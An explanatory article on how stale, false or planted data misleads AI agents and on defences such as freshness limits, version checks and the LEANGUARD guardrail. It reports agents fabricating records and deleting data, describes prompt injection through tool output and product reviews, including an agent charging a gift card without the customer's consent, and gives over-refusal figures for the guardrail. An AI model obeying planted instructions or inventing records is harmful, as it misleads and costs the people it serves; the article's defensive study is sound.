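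The largest group of harms in that collection is the deletion of data or code, with 65 incidents. Another 23 are "silent integrity failures", such as records that an agent made up and presented as real. In these, the agent damaged the data rather than being misled by old data. Public reports probably undercount both silent integrity failures and errors caused by old data, since a deleted database attracts more attention than a wrong refund.

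Surveys are no more conclusive. *57% of enterprises have watched AI agents be confidently wrong* presents a survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site. Among companies running or building a governed context layer, a shared set of business definitions for agents, 78% reported that an agent had been confidently wrong, compared with 20% of companies with no plans for such a layer. VentureBeat says it surveyed 101 organisations in a single round in June 2026.

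If these layers prevented errors, we might expect the opposite result. VentureBeat's *Agent context layers* suggests that the layers help companies notice errors. Companies may also build the layers after a bad failure, or those with the most agents may have both more failures and more reason to build them. A single round of answers can't distinguish between these explanations.

Simform, a software company, cites a Gartner survey of 782 infrastructure and operations leaders. Of those whose AI projects had setbacks, 38% blamed poor or limited data. This figure comes from a source with less of a stake in the result than Atlan, but the survey records managers' opinions about AI projects in general.

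Data problems are evidently common, but none of these figures measures how often outdated data causes a working agent to make a mistake. There is also little evidence of how much the controls help. Winks reports that live metadata, such as definitions and certifications, tripled the accuracy of AI-written database queries in a test of 145. Her other article gives an improvement of 38%. Both results come from Atlan and concern whether the AI writes the right query, not whether it avoids stale data.

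### What a fresh, certified table can still contain

All four controls can pass data that is new and false. If an employee wrongly entered a two-year warranty for the kettle this morning, the entry is fresh, the table is certified and "two years" is a permitted value. The same could happen if the shop loads its agents' logs into a table every night, because a log line saying "replaced under two-year warranty" would arrive on time and in the right format. Lineage could help if it recorded that an agent wrote the line, and if a rule stopped other agents from treating that line as the official warranty.

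An attacker can also use an approved source. A shop might update its table of customer reviews every minute and certify it because staff need it. A review that contains hidden instructions for an agent is still valid text in a text column. Someone who takes over a supplier's account could submit new bank details through the normal feed, on time and in the agreed format.

Other errors arise when an agent combines sources that are each correct. Thoughtworks' *How data agents fail, and why it's a context problem* describes an agent that was asked how often heart-failure patients on Medicare Advantage, one form of US public health insurance, returned to hospital within 30 days. Two databases used different names for this group, and when the agent reconciled them it included patients on Original Medicare. The query ran without an error, and a clinical reviewer noticed the problem days later. Both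 databases could have been accurately certified and the error would still have occurred.

Policies are particularly difficult because their age is a poor guide to whether they still apply. If the shop's manager announces a 30-day window at a meeting and nobody updates the policy page, no system holds the new rule. An agent can also miss a change that was recorded. In an invented example in Workday's *An Agent Walks Into a Bar*, an agent approves an expense claim under a global policy without checking the system where the finance department had updated a regional rule 11 weeks earlier.

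The agent's private memory is another gap. Atlan's *How to Fix AI Agent Memory Loss* treats memory as a separate problem and recommends a product such as Mem0 or Zep alongside a governed layer. Atlan's *Enterprise AI Memory Layer* favours one central layer over "individual per-agent stores". If the refund shop stored its return window centrally, every agent that looked there would get the June change. But the refund agent would still have the spring entry in its own memory, and it might not check the central layer.

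Blocking the price table could lead the purchasing agent to search its memory for the price it paid last time. To prevent this, the shop could include memory entries in its lineage record, so that a change to the policy page or a fault in the price table also flags any entry based on it. The memory system would need to store a link to the source with each entry.

### The cost of false alarms

An agent that reads many sources will often encounter an alarm. MongoDB gives the example of a simple customer service agent that uses nine data sources in four steps. Suppose the monitor on each source raises a false alarm on 1% of days, independently of the others. There will be at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or 8.6%, of days. If the harness stopped the agent at every alarm, the agent would lose about a month a year to false alarms. Lineage can make this worse, because a false alarm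 about one table also flags every table built from it.

Suppose also that each source fails on one day in 500 and that the monitor detects every failure. About one alarm in six is then real, so if buying at outdated prices would cost the shop $2,000, stopping the purchasing agent is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than about $333. Otherwise, the shop would do better to let the order go ahead and warn a member of staff.

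Frequent false alarms also tempt people to loosen the limits. If the price table's owner responds by raising the limit from 24 hours to a week, the next real failure will go unnoticed for six more days.

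## Rechecking the facts at the moment of action

Even with a tight freshness limit, a fact can change after the check. The purchasing agent might read a kettle price at 9:00 from a table that passes the check, then place its order at 9:05, just after the supplier has raised the price. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. The usual remedy is to check again as close to the action as possible.

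### How quickly a checked fact goes out of date

If a fact changes at random moments at an average rate *r*, the chance that it has changed by time *t* after the check is

1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>.

| Time since the check | Fact that changes once a day | Fact that changes once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.002% | Almost zero |
| 5 minutes | 0.35% | 0.001% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 90 days | Almost 100% | 22% |

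A return window rarely changes, so checking it five minutes before the refund is nearly as good as checking it at the last second. Relying on a memory entry from three months ago is much riskier.

The formula also shows when to look again. For short gaps the chance of a change is about *rt*. By the same rule as for doubtful memories, with a check that costs *c* and a possible loss of *L*, the agent should recheck once

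*t* > *c* / (*rL*).

If a lookup costs two cents, a wrong refund loses $120 and the refund window changes once a year, the expected loss from using saved data exceeds the cost of a new lookup after about an hour and a half. With the same lookup cost and a $2,000 loss on a price that changes daily, this takes less than a second, so the purchasing agent should reread the price before every order.

The timing of real changes is less random than the formula assumes. Shops often change prices on the first of the month, and an attacker can choose the worst moment. If someone can time the change, a gap of a few seconds is more dangerous than the table suggests.

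### Gaps of a few seconds

Lilienthal and Hong describe *Mind the Gap* (August 2025) as the first study of this problem in AI agents. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They checked the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand and found that 56 of the 66 sequences include a call that reads something and a later call that depends on it being unchanged.

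They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- **Rewriting the request** to discourage risky plans reduced the number of tasks with such a plan from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the tool calls** for risky pairs detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% in the agent's plans.
- **Fusing two tools into one** cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to think in between.

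Using all three defences reduced the share of completed runs with the flaw from 12% to 8%. If each task ran once, that is a difference of about three tasks, which is weak evidence that the defences prevent flawed runs. The shorter gap is a clearer result. But if the model can't read the first tool's result before the second one acts, the fused tool has to contain the rule for whether to go ahead.

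Web pages have the same problem, and they change often. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) describes a case on the Forbes homepage. An agent chooses where to click, an advertisement loads over that spot while the model is processing, and the agent clicks the advertisement.

They tested ten open-source browser agents on 14 cases, five of them on real websites. In five of the 14 cases, something on the page moved or covered the target. Seven agents failed all five, and the three that avoided the problem click on a named page element instead of a screen position. All ten agents failed the other nine cases, in which a value changed or a time limit ran out. In one, the task was to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning.

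Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one agent. A small program records changes to the page's content and layout while the model plans. Just before the agent clicks, the program checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the click and alerts the user. The agent failed in all 14 cases without the check and avoided the error in all 14 with it, over ten runs of each. A written warning to the model about page changes made no difference.

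The check still leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds of planning. It also stops the agent when a harmless advertisement refreshes. The success measure doesn't count these needless stops, so a program that cancelled every click would have scored just as well. The check compares the page only with its own earlier state, so if the page showed an old price from the start and never updated it, the check would find no change.

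### Comparing version numbers

Databases have a way to close the gap completely, called optimistic concurrency control. It works like this:

1. A program reads a record along with its version number, such as 7.
2. It works out what to write.
3. It sends the new value with the condition "only if the version is still 7".
4. The database compares the numbers and writes the value in one indivisible step, which raises the version to 8.
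5. If another program has already changed the record, the database rejects the write, and the first program has to read the record again.

The comparison and the write have to be a single step. Otherwise, another program could change the record between them, and rechecking would shorten the gap without eliminating it.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, tested this on a system in which several agent sessions edit the same files and wait for approval. In a live run, one session queued a change to a file. A second session then got approval for a newer change to the same file and saved it. When the first change was approved, the system wrote it over the newer one. The system had checked the requester, the file, the type of action and whether the permission was still in force, but not whether the file had changed.

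In 300 controlled tests, the system without a version check made all 160 outdated changes. With the check, it blocked all 160 and still made the 140 valid ones. We would expect a perfect score, since a conflict in these tests is a changed version number, which is what the check compares. The tests confirm that the method works as designed, but they don't measure how often such conflicts happen in practice.

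A version check is harder for the refund shop because the return window and the payment are probably in different systems. The payment service can't compare the policy's version number and send the money in one step unless the two systems share a database or the shop briefly locks the policy. Closing a one-second gap between the check and the payment is hardly worth that effort for a policy that changes once a year, but it could be for the number of kettles left in stock.

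The latest version isn't always the right one, either. If a shop promises customers the return window that applied on the day they bought an item, the rule has to look up the version from that date.

### Approvals that are genuine but out of date

A person's approval can go out of date in the same way. Suppose a manager approves an order for 30 kettles at $30 each, and the supplier raises the price to $36 before the agent sends the order. The approval is genuine, but it was for $900, and the agent is about to spend $1,080.

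Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, describes such an approval as "authentic yet stale". His September 2026 design for engineering projects ties each approval to one exact version of the thing approved, using a digital fingerprint. Immediately before the action, the system checks again:

- whether the item and the policy still match their fingerprints;
- whether the approver still has the authority and hasn't withdrawn the approval;
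- whether someone has already used the approval;
- whether the approval covers this action on this item.

With such a check, the kettle order would go back to the manager because the price is part of what she approved. Koch's paper proposes a design, and he doesn't claim that it has reduced errors in real projects.

An expiry time on approvals is a poor substitute for rechecking the facts. Zhang and colleagues point out that a short limit rejects approvals from people who took time to think, while a long one lets through changes made a minute after the approval.

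### LEANGUARD, from proposal to outcome

*LEANGUARD*, a system from November 2026, combines several of these ideas. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, put a checking program between an agent and its tools. They wrote its rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. In the refund shop, it would work like this:

1. **Proposal.** The agent proposes a $120 refund and, going by its memory, gives the return window as 60 days. LEANGUARD treats the call as a request and accepts none of its claims as fact.
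2. **Snapshot.** A program called an adapter reads the order and the current policy directly from the shop's databases. The customer received the item 45 days ago, and the window is 30 days.
3. **Admission.** LEANGUARD tests the request against the rules. Because 45 is more than 30, it denies the call, and the process ends here.

If the customer had asked on day 12, LEANGUARD would have allowed the refund and continued:

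4. **Dispatch.** It records that this refund is under way before it calls the payment tool.
5. **Effect.** The payment service sends the money.
6. **Outcome.** LEANGUARD records a success, a failure or an unknown result.

Recording the refund before the payment prevents the common mistake of paying it twice. If the connection drops after the money has left, the agent gets an error and may try again. LEANGUARD still lists the refund as under way, so it blocks the second payment.

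At the admission step, LEANGUARD allows a call only if all four of these conditions hold:

- at least one rule permits this kind of action;
- the action meets every requirement that applies;
- no rule forbids it;
- no relevant rule ran into an error, such as missing data.

Rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, a rule can require that the agent has looked up an order before changing it, or that nobody has already exchanged the order.

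### Why text in a tool's output isn't evidence

In the paper's main example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the output of one of the agent's tools. Without LEANGUARD, the agent follows the instruction and charges the price difference to a gift card without asking the customer. LEANGUARD would block the charge even if the attacker added a note claiming that the customer had approved it. Its rule checks that the customer's confirmation is on record and that the gift card is on the customer's account, and both checks fail.

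Text in a tool's output could come from anyone, whether through a customer's message, a product review or an earlier agent's guess, and the guardrail can't reliably tell these apart by reading them. The adapter avoids this problem by reading specific fields, such as an order's owner or status, from a database the organisation trusts. Those fields can also be wrong, but an attacker can't change them just by writing a persuasive sentence.

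The same principle applies to the false supplier claims. The claims agent relied on log lines containing "approved, within return window". A guardrail that looked up each order and the return window, instead of accepting a log line as evidence, would have blocked all 360 claims.

### What the proofs guarantee

Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every policy and every possible history of events, any call LEANGUARD allows satisfies the policy as written in formal logic. The computer checks this proof when the policy is built, so the agent doesn't have to wait for a new proof at each step.

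The guarantee that an agent can't break the rules depends on several assumptions:

- the formal rules say what the organisation actually wants;
- the adapter reports the databases accurately;
- every important call goes through LEANGUARD;
- the record of a customer's consent matches what the customer meant.

The proof can't test any of these assumptions. A language model drafted the rules used in the experiments, and the researchers corrected them by hand, so any mistake they missed would remain. The second assumption also fails if another program changes an order between the snapshot and the payment. Catching that would require a version check at the moment of payment.

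### How LEANGUARD performed

The researchers ran five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, simulated customers need help with shopping, flights or phone service. DTap tests whether attackers can manipulate an agent, either directly or through content it reads. The version of LEANGUARD in the table also tells the agent which rule it broke.

| Measure | Without LEANGUARD | With LEANGUARD |
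|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls that changed something | At least 33 | 0 |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero in the first row follows from the design, since LEANGUARD runs only the calls it allows. The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, or 2%. Because such errors are rare, a guardrail that prevents them can easily do more harm than good, so the drop in completed tasks on τ²-bench matters. The drop was small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

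The drop in completed tasks was much larger on DTap, mostly because agents were allowed to read data but not change it, so they couldn't book a trip, trade a stock or register a patient. This restriction also makes the protection look better than it would if agents could do their jobs. Phone service is the fairest comparison because its ordinary tasks rarely require changes. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed stayed at about 75%.

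### When the guardrail refuses a valid request

τ²-bench gives a better idea of how often strict rules block legitimate actions. Two of LEANGUARD's rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 164 of the 1,702 calls it stopped broke only those two. So about one stop in ten blocked something that the policy's actual rules didn't forbid. Another 72 stops came from faults in the software.

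Nearly all of the 164 broke a rule that limits how often a customer can modify a shopping order. Task completion also fell most in shopping, from 73.9% to 66.0%. The results don't show how much of that drop the extra rule caused.

Many refusals don't have to be final. Sankar and colleagues sorted 1,613 of them by what the agent should have done next:

| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
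| A different tool | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 |
| Different values in the call | 252 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy doesn't allow the action | 153 |

Telling the agent why LEANGUARD refused a call therefore helps. With an explanation, agents made 719 blocked calls instead of 983, and they later completed 9.1% of the refused actions instead of 5.5%. Both completion rates are low, but these are small models, and larger ones might recover more often.

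LEANGUARD can also look for a corrected call itself. In a test on recorded conversations, it found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong values, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the test doesn't show whether they would have helped.

### The refund again, with the right record and the wrong one

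In the original refund example, a guardrail that used only the trace *t* could not distinguish a true 60-day window from a false one. A guardrail that also reads the policy database decides using *g*(*t*, *s*), where *s* is the window in the database. It can refuse the day-45 refund if *s* is 30 and allow it if *s* is 60, even though the agent's steps are identical. It can do this without determining whether the entry in the agent's memory is stale, hallucinated or poisoned.

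Suppose the shop changed its policy in June but nobody updated the database. Then *s* is 60 whether the real window is 60 days or 30, and the guardrail again cannot distinguish the two cases. It allows the refund, and the proof that it followed its rules is still valid.

A wrong record can make the new guardrail worse than the old one. If an employee types 3 instead of 30 in the record, the guardrail will refuse customers whom an agent with a correct memory would have paid.

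| Request | Window in agent's memory | Window in database | Real window | Rule uses memory | Rule uses database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 45 | 60 | 30 | 30 | Wrongly pays | Correctly refuses |
| Day 45 | 60 | 60 | 30 | Wrongly pays | Wrongly pays |
| Day 12 | 30 | 3 | 30 | Correctly pays | Wrongly refuses |

The shop's $6,000 daily cap limits the loss in the second row but not the third, because a refusal costs the shop no money that day. To catch the third case, the shop would need an alarm for a sudden rise in refusals.

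Koch excludes this kind of error from his design. He writes that if an organisation accepts a wrong requirement, it needs other controls, such as organisational ones. The shop could have a second person approve every change to the policy database. It could also reject any window shorter than 14 days, which would catch the typing error. Neither measure would catch a missed update, but regularly comparing the database with the decision the manager signed would.

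### What each layer contributes

Controls on data determine what a guardrail may accept as evidence. Koch makes this precise by giving each source a list of the things it can establish. If a piece of evidence *e* claims to establish certain properties, the system accepts only

properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*)),

where Cap is the list for that source and ∩ means the items that appear in both. In the refund shop, the carrier's system could establish when a parcel arrived but not how long the return window is. A customer's message could establish that she wants a refund but not that she is entitled to one. Koch's strict version rejects evidence outright if it claims more than its source can establish.

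Controls on execution then compare the proposed action with that evidence and limit the damage from errors that remain.

| Control | Layer | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy database counts as evidence of the window | Data | False windows from memory, messages and logs | A wrong entry in the database |
| Agents can't edit the policy database | Data | A guess or planted entry that becomes official | A person's mistake |
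| A rule compares each refund with the database before payment | Execution | Refunds outside the recorded window | Refunds that match a wrong record |
| Refunds stop at $6,000 a day | Execution | Losses above the cap | Losses below it, and wrong refusals |

The data controls do little without the rule that uses them, and the rule depends on those controls. A correct policy database didn't help the original refund agent because the agent never checked it. If the agent could edit the database, it might change the 30 days to match its mistaken memory, and the rule would then approve every late refund.

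The rule can also help find bad data. When an agent proposes a 60-day window and the database has 30, one of them is wrong. The shop can send the mismatch to whoever maintains the agent's memory, so they can correct the entry and look for other records that depend on it.

### Slow and unavailable sources

Checking again usually takes little time compared with the time the model takes to choose an action. The browser check by Jiang and colleagues added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model typically needed 5 to 15 seconds. A guardrail that needs several facts can request them at the same time, so it waits only for the slowest response. It can also skip the check for actions that change nothing, such as looking up an order.

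A source that doesn't respond is a bigger problem. LEANGUARD refuses the action if it can't get the evidence. This matters most for rules that require something to be absent. Suppose a rule allows refunds to anyone who isn't on a list of known fraudsters. If the list fails to load, a program that treats it as empty will find no match and pay the refund. LEANGUARD treats the missing list as an error and denies the call.

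Refusing everything during an outage can be too strict. If the policy database goes down and the guardrail has a copy from an hour ago, the chance that a policy that changes once a year has changed since then is about 0.01%. On a $120 refund, that is an expected loss of less than two cents, so the shop would do better to use the copy than to make the customer wait. It should still set a maximum age for the copy, and perhaps a lower daily cap until the database is back.

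A payment that relies on a supplier's bank details should wait, however, because the loss could be much larger and an attacker who has just changed those details might cause the outage on purpose.

### Facts that no database holds

Some facts aren't in any system of record. The shop's databases don't show whether a customer dropped the kettle or whether a returned coat looks worn. A guardrail can't look these up, however good its rules are.

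The system can create a record of a customer's wishes by asking the customer. LEANGUARD shows the customer the exact action and its details, and the confirmation is valid once, for that action only. But someone or something has to turn the conversation into that record, and the language model that did this in the experiments sometimes got it wrong. In one case, the recorded approval left out the customer's limit on what to pay.

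Consent was also the most common point of disagreement when another model reviewed LEANGUARD's decisions. The reviewer flagged 182 allowed calls as violations. In 71 of them, LEANGUARD had a matching confirmation on record, but the reviewer, which read only the conversation, judged that the customer hadn't agreed.

For questions of judgment, such as whether a coat looks worn, the shop can ask an employee to inspect the coat, or it can choose an action it can reverse. For example, it might offer store credit until the coat arrives and pay cash after the inspection.

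A guardrail on tool calls also can't check what an agent merely tells someone. In DTap, attacks that needed only a harmful reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with LEANGUARD, compared with 41.0% without it.
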